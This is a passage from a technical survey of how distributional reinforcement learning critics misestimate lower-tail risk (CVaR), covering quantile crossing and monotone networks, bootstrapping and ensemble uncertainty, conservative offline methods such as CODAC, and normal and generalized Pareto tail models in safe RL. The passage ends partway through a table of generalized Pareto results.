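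Crossing can distort other statistics too. Zhou, Wang and Feng used an exploration bonus based on how far the outputs for the upper half of the quantile levels lie from the median. In one state of the game Montezuma's Revenge, crossed outputs inflated the bonus for moving right, so the agent preferred it to jumping right, which had the higher estimated mean and would have let the agent catch a rope.

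### What sorting guarantees

Sorting is the simplest repair. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2009), in *Improving Point and Interval Estimators of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement*, proved that putting an estimate of an increasing function into increasing order never moves it further from the truth, as measured by the average error over the whole curve. For two quantiles the reason is easy to see. Let $a\le b$ be the true values and $x>y$ the crossed estimates of them. Then for any $p\ge1$,

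$$|y-a|^p+|x-b|^p\le|x-a|^p+|y-b|^p .$$

Swapping the estimates cannot increase the total error, and sorting a longer list is a series of such swaps.

The guarantee covers the combined error across all levels, but not the error in CVaR. In the example with ten outputs, suppose the true quantiles at the first three levels are −3, −2.5 and −2, and the other seven outputs are correct. Sorting reduces the sum of the absolute errors from 11.5 to 9.5. But the true CVaR at 20% is −2.75, so the error in CVaR grows from 1.25 to 4.75. If the true quantiles are −9, −6 and −2 instead, sorting removes all the error. Whether to sort therefore depends on whether the −9 is a real loss at the wrong level or a bad estimate.

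When the outputs differ only because of noise, sorting them makes the agent too pessimistic. If the return is certain and each of the ten outputs has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the CVaR at 20% computed from the sorted outputs is on average 1.27 too low. Computing it from the outputs' assigned quantile levels, without sorting, avoids this bias.

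Sorting can also be part of training. *A Cramér Distance perspective on Quantile Regression based Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lhéritier and Bondoux, 2022) replaces the quantile loss with the squared Cramér distance between the predicted and target distributions, computed from a single sorted list of the predicted and target returns. Shuffling the network's outputs does not change this loss, so an output's position no longer indicates its quantile level, and an agent has to sort the outputs before it computes CVaR.

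Lhéritier and Bondoux also proved that their loss and the plain quantile loss have gradients in the same direction when the outputs are in order. Their loss makes crossing irrelevant but does not correct the other errors of quantile regression.

### Non-negative increments

A network can guarantee the order if it outputs the gaps between quantiles and keeps every gap non-negative. NC-QR-DQN, the critic of Zhou, Wang and Feng, computes

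$$\theta_i=b+c\sum_{j\le i}\phi_j ,$$

where the $\phi_j$ are positive shares that add up to 1, $b$ is an offset and $c\ge0$ sets the range. With shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an offset of −12 and a range of 10, the outputs are −10, −7 and −2.

The network keeps $c$ non-negative with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If $c$ reaches 0, every output equals $b$ and the critic predicts a single return with no spread. The gradient through the ReLU is then also 0, so training may not correct this. Lhéritier and Bondoux saw this in a test where the return was −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 otherwise. In some of 100 runs, the network settled on one of the two values. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function that is always positive solved the problem.

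NC-QR-DQN has fixed levels. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to randomly drawn levels, as in IQN. Outputs from two different draws can cross even when each draw's outputs are built by adding up increments. The paper's critic, NDQFN, therefore keeps a fixed set of levels, starts from a learned value at the 0.1% level, adds non-negative increments, and joins the resulting points with straight lines.

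Straight lines between estimated quantiles smooth out a sudden jump in return, such as the one from −40 to 10 at the 2% level for the delivery robot's ramp. Even if NDQFN estimates the quantiles at 0.1% and 1/32 (about 3.1%) exactly, the line between them reaches about −9 at the 2% level, so CVaR at 2% comes out at about −25 instead of −40.

### Monotone splines

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Monotonic Splines* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the straight lines between NDQFN's points with smooth curves. Its network outputs the widths and heights of bins, and the slope of the quantile function at each boundary between them. In each bin, a ratio of two quadratic functions connects the endpoints with the required slopes. Since all heights and slopes are positive, the curve always rises. The network can also place narrow bins where the quantile function changes quickly,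 whereas NDQFN's points stay at fixed levels. *Learning quantile functions without quantile crossing for distribution-free time series forecasting* (Park, Maddix Robinson and colleagues, 2022) develops increments and splines to prevent crossing in forecasts.

Luo and colleagues fix the spline's slope at levels 0 and 1 to a small positive number. This makes the curve nearly flat at the very bottom of the tail, where the true quantile function is often steepest. A narrow first bin can limit the error, but the critic must learn that bin from the few returns in that part of the tail.

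### Gaps around a mean

The most recent of these designs, the non-crossing quantile (NQ) network of Shen and colleagues, predicts the average of all quantiles, $v$, and strictly positive gaps $g_i$. The output at the $k$-th of $m$ levels is

$$\theta_k=v-\bar g+\sum_{i=1}^{k}g_i,\qquad \bar g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(m+1-j)\,g_j .$$

Subtracting $\bar g$ ensures that the outputs average exactly $v$.

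For ordinary quantile regression, Shen and colleagues prove that with $n$ samples the expected excess of the quantile loss over its minimum is at most of order

$$m^2(\log n)^7\,n^{-2s/(2s+d)} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of input features and $s$ measures how smoothly the true quantiles vary with them. Apart from logarithms, no method can achieve a better dependence on $n$ in the worst case. The rate can still be slow. With ten features and $s=2$, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data, even ignoring the logarithms. The theorem also averages the loss over all levels, so the lowest one contributes only $1/m$ of it.

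The theorem for reinforcement learning bounds how much expected return an agent loses if it chooses actions by the estimated mean. It allows heavy-tailed rewards, requiring only a finite absolute moment of some order above 1. But it does not bound the error in CVaR or the losses of an agent that chooses actions by CVaR.

### Game scores

Most of the evidence for these repairs consists of Atari scores, as percentages of human performance:

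| Comparison | Games | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC-QR-DQN and QR-DQN | 57 | 222% and 193% | 1,598% and 864% |
| NDQFN and an improved IQN | 55 | 212% and 224% | 1,724% and 1,207% |
| QR-DQN with Cramér loss and standard QR-DQN | 57 | 201% and 182% | not reported |

The first comparison may not be like for like, because NC-QR-DQN used the exploration bonus and it is unclear whether the QR-DQN score in the table did. The conference's meta-review of *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also lists one unresolved concern, about how accurately the paper reproduced the baseline results.

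Except when exploring, the agents in the table chose actions by the mean of the outputs, which does not depend on their order. QR-DQN's training targets do not depend on the order either, because the loss compares each output with every target return. Any gain in score must therefore come from how the new network or loss changes learning. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better estimate of the distribution changes the agent's policy.

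The other experiments have the same limitation. Luo and colleagues got the best test scores with splines on eight of nine simulated robot tasks with added noise, again with policies that maximize the mean. Shen and colleagues' network did better than NC-QR-DQN on most of the six Atari games they tested, using three runs each. Both networks rule out crossing, so something else caused the difference. For these games, Shen and colleagues also replaced their strictly positive gap function with a ReLU, which they warn elsewhere can produce gaps of zero.

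### Accuracy in the tail

Shen and colleagues also compared estimated quantiles with the true ones in regression problems without bootstrapping. They trained each network on 512 samples and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average absolute error on two problems, one with a linear trend and heavy-tailed noise, the other with a wave-shaped trend and noise of varying size.

| Network | Linear, 5% level | Linear, median | Wave, 5% level | Wave, median |
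|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering constraint | 0.363 | 0.078 | 0.284 | 0.228 |
| NQ network | 0.296 | 0.085 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| Lowest quantile plus gaps | 0.604 | 0.085 | 0.416 | 0.194 |
| NC-QR-DQN design | 0.506 | 0.120 | 0.625 | 0.191 |

The NQ network reduced the error at the 5% level by about a fifth. The other two ordered networks made it considerably worse than no constraint did, even on the wave problem, where they improved the median. The experiment did not test levels below 5%.

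Luo and colleagues compared learned quantile functions with simulated returns in a small grid world. QR-DQN's quantile estimates crossed. NC-QR-DQN's were in order, but they were too low at the start state and had collapsed to a single value at another state. Over 15 states and ten training runs, 55 of NDQFN's 150 quantile functions rose above the highest possible return, compared with 6 of the spline critic's. This check covers only the upper end of the distribution, so it doesn't measure how often the critics misstate the lower tail. All four critics still led to the optimal policy.

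### Errors that ordering leaves in place

Keeping quantiles in order does not make them accurate, since adding 5 to every correct value preserves the order but makes every value wrong. Enforcing order also does not change the fixed point of the exact quantile recursion, because the projection already produces ordered quantiles. In the earlier example with an endless 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the fixed point of the 51-quantile critic has no crossing but leaves out the catastrophe. The example also contradicts a theorem of Zhou, Wang and Feng, which states that the fixed point of their non-crossing critic equals the projection of the true return distribution. This equality does not hold in general when transitions are random.

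Adding up increments also lets errors at other levels affect the lowest output. If a network starts from the lowest quantile and adds gaps, every other output depends on that starting value, so the losses at all levels train it. Suppose the lowest of ten outputs is correct, but the top five are so high that returns fall below each of them 10 percentage points more often than they should. The losses for those five outputs together push the starting value down by $0.5h$ per update on average, while the loss at the lowest level can push it up by at most $0.05h$.

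This may explain an asymmetry in the experiments of Shen and colleagues. The noise in their linear problem is symmetric, but the network that starts from the lowest quantile had an error of 0.604 at the 5% level and 0.298 at the 95% level. The unconstrained network's errors at those levels were 0.363 and 0.346.

The NQ network starts from the mean, which spreads such errors more evenly, but an error in the middle of the distribution still shifts the tail. If a network with ten outputs overestimates the gap between the fifth and sixth by 4 and nothing else changes, the first five outputs fall by 2 and the last five rise by 2. The mean stays the same, but CVaR at 20% falls by 2.

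## Errors from function approximation and bootstrapping

A neural network uses the same weights to predict the return distributions of all states, so it can predict a lower tail for a state whose return is certain, or miss the tail for a state where a loss is likely. Bootstrapping passes either error on to earlier states.

### States the network cannot tell apart

Suppose a network gives the same output for two states. The return is always 0 from the first state and always −10 from the second, and 95% of the training data for the two states come from the first. The critic fits the mixture, which puts probability 0.95 on 0 and 0.05 on −10. Its CVaR at 10% is (0.05 × (−10) + 0.05 × 0)/0.1 = −5 for both states, although the true values are 0 and −10. If the agent also has an action that always returns −6, it rejects that action in both states, and in the second state it gets −10 instead of −6.

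Both returns are deterministic. The 5% is only the dangerous state's share of the data, so it changes with the data. If the agent learns to avoid that state and its share drops to 1%, the estimated CVaR rises to −1, although the return from that state is still −10.

Bootstrapping spreads this error to states that the network can distinguish. Suppose one step earlier, one action always leads to the safe state and another always leads to the dangerous one. Complete episodes would give returns of 0 and −10. But one-step targets use the critic's prediction at the next state, which is the same mixture in both cases, so the critic again gives −5 for both actions.

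If the agent's observation is identical in the two states, perhaps because a fault is hidden inside the robot, the mixture is the correct distribution given what the agent can observe. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) measures how much of the spread in returns comes from such hidden differences. This aliasing index takes several saved copies of a game that share an observation and divides the variation in their mean returns by the total spread of returns. In the example the index is 1, because all the spread comes from not knowing which state the agent is in. False predictions of risk were no rarer where the index was low, so hidden information does not explain them. But the index can't detect a network that ignores a visible difference, because it only compares copies with the same observation.

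### Linear critics

A linear critic multiplies a state's features by learned weights, so it makes the same prediction for any two states with the same features, no matter how much data it has. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (Bellemare, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) gave the first convergence proof for a distributional critic with function approximation, using a linear categorical critic and a fixed policy.

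One variant of C51 drops the softmax, which makes all the critic's outputs positive and forces them to sum to 1. It instead minimizes the Cramér distance to the target plus a penalty when the outputs do not sum to 1. Without the penalty, training may not converge to a single point. S51, an Atari agent trained this way, often put negative probability on returns that could not occur, although its outputs still summed to nearly 1.

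Negative probabilities can produce a CVaR that no real distribution could have. Suppose a critic outputs probabilities of −0.05, 0.15 and 0.90 for returns of −10, 0 and 10. The cumulative probability reaches 0.1 at the return of 0, so the usual formula gives a CVaR at 10% of (−0.05 × (−10))/0.1 = 5. The average of the worst tenth of outcomes is therefore higher than the best outcome in that tenth, which is 0.

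The theorem says that the squared error of the fixed point is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best linear approximation, or 100 times when the discount factor is 0.99. This error is an average over states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so a state that accounts for 0.1% of visits can have a very poor estimate without affecting the average much. Bellemare and colleagues also derived a bound on the error in the mean, but it is looser than the known bound for a linear critic that learns only the mean.

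Later papers study how much data a linear critic needs. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) analyzes a linear categorical critic that learns from sampled transitions. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, add a technique that reduces the variance of the updates. With this technique, the number of samples required stops growing with the number of atoms once there are many atoms, and they conclude that learning the whole distribution is no harder than learning its mean. These results apply to a given policy and fixed features, not to a network that learns its own features. Even with more data, a linear critic cannot distinguish states whose features are identical.

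### Spread left over from training

The critic's targets depend on the policy, so the predicted lower tail can still include returns from a mistake the policy no longer makes. Suppose an agent used to take a final action with a return of −10 half the time, and now always takes one with a return of 0. A tabular categorical critic replaces 1% of its distribution with the new target at each update. The estimated probability of −10 therefore stays above 10% for about 160 updates. During that time, CVaR at 10% stays at −10, while the mean rises from −5 to −1.

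Earlier states bootstrap from later ones, so their estimates take longer to correct. At a state ten steps further back, with one update per state in each round, the estimated CVaR at 10% stays at −10 for nearly 1,400 rounds. In practice, the policy usually changes again before the old probability has disappeared.

Random errors in training add to the spread. Suppose a return is certain, but each quantile output has an unrelated error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Bootstrapping treats the scattered outputs as possible returns and passes them to the preceding state, where new errors add to the old ones. If the errors at successive states are also unrelated, the variance of the outputs approaches

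$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the standard deviation reaches about 0.7, seven times the error at a single state.

In Breakout, one of the simplified Atari games in the MinAtar collection, Prasad found that critics predicted a spread of returns even after the ball was lost and the outcome was settled. In the clearest cases, all 2,000 simulated futures gave the same return, but the critic still predicted widely spread distributions. Prasad attributes such spread to projection, optimization noise and bootstrapping from a changing policy. QR-DQN, C51 and IQN all showed it, so it cannot be due to any single way of representing the distribution. The same architecture could fit the true distributions when Prasad trained it on them directly, which rules out a simple lack of capacity. The spread also varied between training runs. The strongest risk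 estimates from one run were typically only about 4% as large in other runs. That fits optimization noise better than a property of the game, but the experiments do not establish how much each cause contributes.

### Adding noise on purpose

Some algorithms inject noise into training to help a network explore different weights. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, do this for an ensemble of critics that predict mean reward. Their algorithm also has an IQN critic that predicts the distribution of costs, and the policy must keep those costs below a limit. In an ablation, they used the noisy optimizer for the cost critic as well. Its update to the weights $\phi$ is

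$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,(\nabla L+a\,\zeta)+\sqrt{2\eta T^{-1}}\,\xi ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla L$ the gradient of the loss, $\zeta$ a term based on recent gradients with weight $a$, and $\xi$ fresh normal noise whose size depends on the setting $T^{-1}$.

Keswani and colleagues compared this noisy optimizer with AdamW, a standard one, on three simulated robots with a speed limit. With the noisy optimizer, the Walker2d robot's returns became more volatile, and it did not stay consistently safe late in training. On HalfCheetah, the cost estimates oscillated more and settled more slowly. They conclude that the noise disrupts quantile regression, which makes CVaR estimates inaccurate and leads to constraint violations.

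The training curves support the claim of instability better than the claim about CVaR, because the ablation does not compare the critic's estimates with the true CVaR. The experiments used a level of 0.5, so CVaR was the average over the worst half of outcomes, which is weak evidence about rare disasters. The two optimizers also scale the gradient differently, so noise may not be the only cause.

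As before, the error in CVaR at level $\alpha$ is at most $\delta/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the root mean square error of the quantiles. Keswani and colleagues note that lowering the cost limit by this amount could guarantee safety. With a limit of 25 and $\delta=5$, the limit would drop to about 18 at $\alpha=0.5$, but to 2.6 at $\alpha=0.05$. They leave the limit unchanged, partly because the training loss becomes low, which they take as a sign that $\delta$ is small. But a bootstrapping critic can match its own targets closely and still be far from the true returns.

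Their algorithm adjusts its cost penalty using the measured costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate, and it kept average costs below the limit in all ten main test tasks. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that a similar algorithm with an IQN cost critic failed to satisfy its CVaR constraints at the same level, and suggests that IQN's estimate is hard to optimize. WCSAC, an earlier algorithm of this type, relies on the critic for the penalty too, so underestimating the tail also weakens the penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

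### Chance and ignorance in one output

A critic's training loss does not require it to predict a wide distribution at an unfamiliar input. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so far enough from the data their outputs continue in straight lines. Suppose the training data cover a feature $x$ between 0 and 1, and the gap between the 5% and 95% quantile outputs narrows steadily from 6 to 4 over that range. If that trend continues, the gap is 0 at $x=3$, and the critic predicts a nearly certain return there. If the gap had widened from 4 to 6 instead, it would be 10 at $x=3$, even though the critic has no data there in either case. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes the uncertainty estimates of ReLU networks as arbitrary for extreme inputs.

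Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the spread of quantile outputs mixes chance with ignorance. They consider all the networks that are plausible given the data, weighted by a Bayesian posterior distribution. Let $y_i(\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ at the $i$-th quantile level. They define

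$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\,y_i(\theta)\big],\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\,y_i(\theta)\big].$$

The epistemic part is the variance across networks at each quantile level, averaged over the levels. The aleatoric part is the variance across levels of the quantile curve averaged over networks. The two add up to the total variance.

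An agent with a single network can only measure the spread of that network's outputs. The law of total variance gives its average over plausible networks:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_i\,y_i(\theta)\big]=\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}+\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}-\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\bar y(\theta)\big],$$

where $\bar y(\theta)$ is the average of one network's outputs. If ignorance shifts all the outputs together, the last two terms cancel and the spread is correct. If it moves them separately, most of the ignorance looks like chance.

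Clements and colleagues show that two networks sampled from the posterior are enough for unbiased estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates the epistemic part, and the covariance of their outputs across levels estimates the aleatoric part. Suppose two networks predict (−3, −1, 1, 3) and (1, −3, 3, −1) at four levels. Each network's outputs have a variance of 5, which would normally suggest a risky action. But the covariance is 0 and half the mean squared difference is 5, so the method attributes all the spread to epistemic uncertainty.

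This separation fails if the network forces its quantiles into increasing order. Sorting the second set of outputs makes it identical to the first, so the epistemic estimate becomes 0 and the aleatoric estimate 5. More generally, two increasing lists never have a negative covariance, so when a network's outputs are ordered, epistemic uncertainty can be counted as aleatoric even before the network has seen any data.

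In a small grid world, Clements and colleagues tested an agent that subtracts half the estimated aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean. A risky route along a cliff had an expected return of 4.8, with a 5% chance that wind would blow the agent off the ledge. A safe route always returned 4. Agents that used the two-network estimate and agents that used the spread of a single network both learned to take the safe route. The single-network agents overestimated the risk, so they took longer to find the safe route and fell more often during learning.

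Their estimates are also limited when the critic bootstraps, because both auxiliary networks train on the same targets, which come from a separate value network. If that network wrongly predicts a safe return at the next state, the auxiliary networks can both learn the mistake and make matching predictions. Clements and colleagues describe what the estimates still capture as "one-step" epistemic uncertainty. It helps find actions the agent has rarely tried, but it does not measure ignorance about the whole return.

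### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

An ensemble extends the idea to several critics. Their differences are useful only if training lets them differ where data are lacking. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) lists ways to encourage this, such as training the members on different resamples of the data or giving them different losses, forms or priors. If a quantile's errors are normal and independent across members, increasing the ensemble from two members to ten reduces the relative standard error of the estimated error variance from 141% to 47%.

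*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) adds a fixed, randomly initialized network to each trained one. At quantile level $\tau$, member $k$ predicts $f_k(\tau)+\beta\,p_k(\tau)$, where $f_k$ is the trained network, $p_k$ the fixed one and $\beta$ a weight. Where data are plentiful, training makes $f_k$ cancel $p_k$, so the members' predictions can agree. Elsewhere the random parts remain and the predictions differ. The size of these differences depends on $\beta$, which the designer chooses, and not on how bad an unseen outcome could be.

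The method measures ignorance by the variance of the members' mean returns, which can miss disagreement about the tail. Suppose one member predicts the delivery robot's corridor distribution for an action (8 or 10 with equal probability), and another predicts the ramp distribution (a 2% chance of −40 and otherwise 10). Both means are 9, so the variance is 0, although the CVaR at 10% is 8 for the first prediction and 0 for the second. The quantile-by-quantile measure of Clements and colleagues gives 24.

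How the agent combines the ensemble members' predictions also matters. If one of five members predicts a return of −40 with certainty and the other four predict 10 with certainty, averaging their quantiles gives a return of 0 with certainty. Pooling their predictions as equally likely possibilities gives a 20% chance of −40, so the CVaR at 10% is −40. Pooling again mixes uncertainty about the return distribution with randomness in the return itself, but a cautious agent may want that. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* instead uses disagreement to compute an optimistic bound on each cost quantile, which encourages the agent to try actions whose costs are uncertain.

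Agreement among ensemble members does not show that their prediction is correct. They can all miss an accident absent from the data, confuse the same two states or drop a rare loss in the same projection. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* objects that there was no explicit evidence that ensemble estimates of ignorance narrow as data accumulate. Prasad found that averaging five critics removed some false predictions of risk, but the strongest predictions remained unreliable.

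### Actions missing from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test actions in the environment. The policy may choose actions that are not in the data, and the critic then has to predict their returns. Bootstrapping uses these predictions in the targets for actions that are in the data. New experience never corrects the predictions, and a policy that maximizes them tends to select actions that the critic overestimates.

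CODAC, from Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, lowers the predicted quantiles of such actions. Let $t$ be the target quantile at some level and $q$ the critic's estimate. With squared error, the critic minimizes

$$(q-t)^2+w\,c_0(s,a)\,q,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=t-\frac{w\,c_0(s,a)}{2}.$$

Here $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $c_0=(\mu-\hat\pi)/\hat\pi$ compares the action's probability $\mu$ under a chosen policy with its share $\hat\pi$ in the data. With $\mu=0.5$ and $w=1$, an action that makes up 5% of the data has $c_0=9$, and the penalty lowers all its quantiles by 4.5. An action that makes up 95% has a slightly negative $c_0$, so its quantiles rise by 0.24. Adding a constant makes every $c_0$ positive, as the guarantee requires.

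Ma and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with a large enough penalty, every learned quantile is at or below its true value with high probability. The learned CVaR at any level is then at or below the true CVaR. They also prove that the penalty widens the average gap between the quantiles of actions typical of the data and those of actions favoured by $\mu$.

The required penalty can be enormous. At every state and action, the downward shift must be at least

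$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\zeta}\left(\frac{5S\,\ln(4SA/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the number of samples of that state and action, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $\zeta$ is a lower limit on the density of returns. The density must integrate to 1, so $1/\zeta$ is at least the width of the range of returns. With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 samples of each pair and $\delta=0.05$, the shift has to be at least 2.3 times that width. Reducing it to a tenth of the width takes about 520,000 samples of each pair, and bootstrapping at a discount factor of 0.99 can still multiply it by 100.

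The proof assumes a table rather than a network and requires the data to include every action in each state they cover. For an action with no samples, $\Delta$ is infinite. The guarantee therefore does not cover the problem that CODAC is meant to solve in practice. The lower limit on the density also rules out a gap between ordinary returns and a rare loss, like the one on the ramp.

Since the shift is the same at every level, it cannot restore a missing tail. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 8 with certainty for an unseen action that actually returns −40 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. Lowering the estimated CVaR at 10% to its true value of −40 requires a downward shift of 48. The same shift lowers the estimated mean to −40, although the true mean is 5.

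CODAC's network version was conservative in the experiments, but often far from accurate. Ma and colleagues compared its estimates with simulated returns of a walking robot, running 100 episodes from each of ten starting states. After training on one mixed dataset, the critic predicted a CVaR at 10% of 59.9, while simulation gave 85.6. On another, it predicted −127.8, while simulation gave 265.3. ORAAC, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data instead of lowering the critic's estimates, predicted a mean return of about 770,000 in one test where simulation gave 118.

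In a navigation task, CODAC learned to avoid a risky region entirely, using data from a risk-neutral agent that had spent 94 time steps there over 100 episodes. On one Walker2d dataset, however, the version of CODAC that maximized CVaR achieved a lower CVaR (902) than the version that maximized the mean (1,159). Ma and colleagues suggest that the higher variance of CVaR estimates made training unstable. They also chose the penalty's strength by running policies in the environment, which a user with only offline data could not do.

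Recent work changes either the penalty or the policy. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes distorting the quantiles so that pessimism varies across quantile levels. A simple distortion would replace the quantile at level $\tau$ with the one at $\tau^2$. This would lower a wide distribution more than a narrow one but leave a deterministic return unchanged, so it would not help if the critic wrongly predicted a deterministic return for an unseen action.

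*RAMAC* (2025) constrains the policy instead of changing the quantiles. It maximizes the critic's CVaR while a second term rewards the policy for imitating the actions in the data. This reduces how often the agent relies on predictions for unfamiliar actions, but imitation can also preserve the risky habits of whoever collected the data, an objection Ma and colleagues raised against ORAAC. Another option is to learn a model of the environment, but *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) warns that such models require a lot of computation and that their errors can compound over many steps.

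*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested CODAC's penalty in a scheduling algorithm that maximizes the expected result. Replacing a penalty on the mean with CODAC's penalty on the whole distribution worsened the average gap, which measures schedule quality, by 1.59% at the best setting and by 2.00% to 5.30% at other moderate ones. The strongest penalty also made training unstable. The comparison shows that the extra pessimism can worsen average schedule quality, but not whether it would have protected a risk-averse policy, because the policy tested used only the mean.

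## Fitting a parametric tail: normal and generalized Pareto models

When low returns are too scarce to estimate each extreme quantile separately, an algorithm can assume a shape for the tail and estimate only its parameters. A normal distribution has two parameters, the mean and the variance. The generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model of extremes, also has two but describes only the tail. With either model, estimates in the far tail depend heavily on the assumed shape. Most of these methods work with costs or losses rather than returns, so the worst outcomes are in the upper tail.

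### A normal distribution of costs

WCSAC, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a critic to predict the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ of the discounted future cost. It treats the cost as normally distributed, so its CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt v ,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha=0.1$ this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. As *GIN* (2022) describes it, the policy then maximizes predicted reward minus a weighted CVaR, under the condition that CVaR stays below a limit. A 2023 version of WCSAC replaced the normal critic with IQN.

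The mean and variance together are Bellman closed, so a critic can learn them without the rounding errors of fixed quantile levels. *TRC* (2023), another method with a normal model, learns the average cost and the average squared cost, and computes the variance by subtracting the square of the average cost from the average squared cost. But even if the mean and variance are exact, the formula gives the same CVaR for any two distributions that share them.

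Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The normal formula puts CVaR at 63 for the worst 10% and 90 for the worst 1%, when both are 100. For the worst half, it overestimates CVaR, giving 34 instead of 20. If the cost is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the formula gives a 10% CVaR of 138, although no episode can cost more than 100.

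Costs separate like this in practice. Tetteh and Fleming found a low-cost and a high-cost cluster in 200 episodes of one trained policy for the simulated robot HalfCheetah. In 85 of those episodes, the cost was more than ten times the safety limit.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) defends an earlier normal critic on practical grounds. Training has to compute CVaR at every update, often for several risk levels, and a closed formula takes little computation. The paper concedes that a normal distribution has a single peak and light tails, but argues that this matters less because the loss from a collision is limited. However, a limit on the loss does little to keep the CVaR estimate accurate. In the example with ten high-loss episodes, no loss exceeds 100, but the formula still understates the 10% CVaR by more than a third.

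### WCSAC and OQ-SAC on four robots

In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming compared their own implementation of the normal WCSAC with OQ-SAC, which uses three quantile critics for cost. Each critic has 16 outputs, and the policy's penalty is based on the average of the four highest. The tasks were simulated robots with a speed limit, where each step above the limit adds 1 to the episode's cost and the total should not exceed 25. The CVaR in the table is the average cost of the worst 10 of 100 episodes, averaged over training runs.

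| Robot | Return: OQ-SAC | Return: WCSAC | 10% CVaR of cost: OQ-SAC | 10% CVaR of cost: WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 2,756 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,656 | −683 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 481 | 10.7 | 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1,016 | 1.0 | 179.8 |

WCSAC kept CVaR within the limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was negative. OQ-SAC kept CVaR within the limit in every run except one of the five on Walker2d, where CVaR was 28.3.

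Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the normal distribution did not cause WCSAC's result on Hopper. A variant of OQ-SAC averaged all 16 cost quantiles, so it penalized only the mean cost and ignored the shape of the tail. Its CVaR on Hopper was 0.5 and its return 1,246. The weight on the cost penalty may matter more. Tetteh and Fleming set it to 5 for WCSAC on every robot, but chose values between 20 and 30 for OQ-SAC depending on the robot. OQ-SAC also explored differently and trained more often on costly transitions. Comparing WCSAC with OQ-SAC therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the normal assumption, and it doesn't check either critic's predicted CVaR against the true one.

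### The generalized Pareto tail

Extreme value theory models only the losses beyond a high threshold $u$ and leaves the rest of the distribution alone. If a loss $X$ exceeds $u$, the *excess* is $Y=X-u$. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem says that for a broad class of distributions, the excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises towards the top of the range:

$$P(Y\le y)\approx 1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

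The scale $\sigma$ stretches the distribution, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly the tail thins out. With $\xi=0$, the excesses follow an exponential distribution. A positive shape gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, and the average loss is infinite when $\xi\ge1$. A negative shape caps the excesses at $\sigma/|\xi|$.

Let $p_u$ be the probability of a loss above the threshold. For a smaller probability $\alpha$, the loss that $X$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and the average loss beyond it, are

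$$q_\alpha=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\right],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=q_\alpha+\frac{\sigma+\xi(q_\alpha-u)}{1-\xi}.$$

For $\xi=0$ they become $u+\sigma\ln(p_u/\alpha)$ and $q_\alpha+\sigma$.

Suppose losses exceed a threshold of 10 in 5% of episodes and the scale is 2. The results for four shapes are:

| Shape | 1% quantile | 1% CVaR | 0.1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
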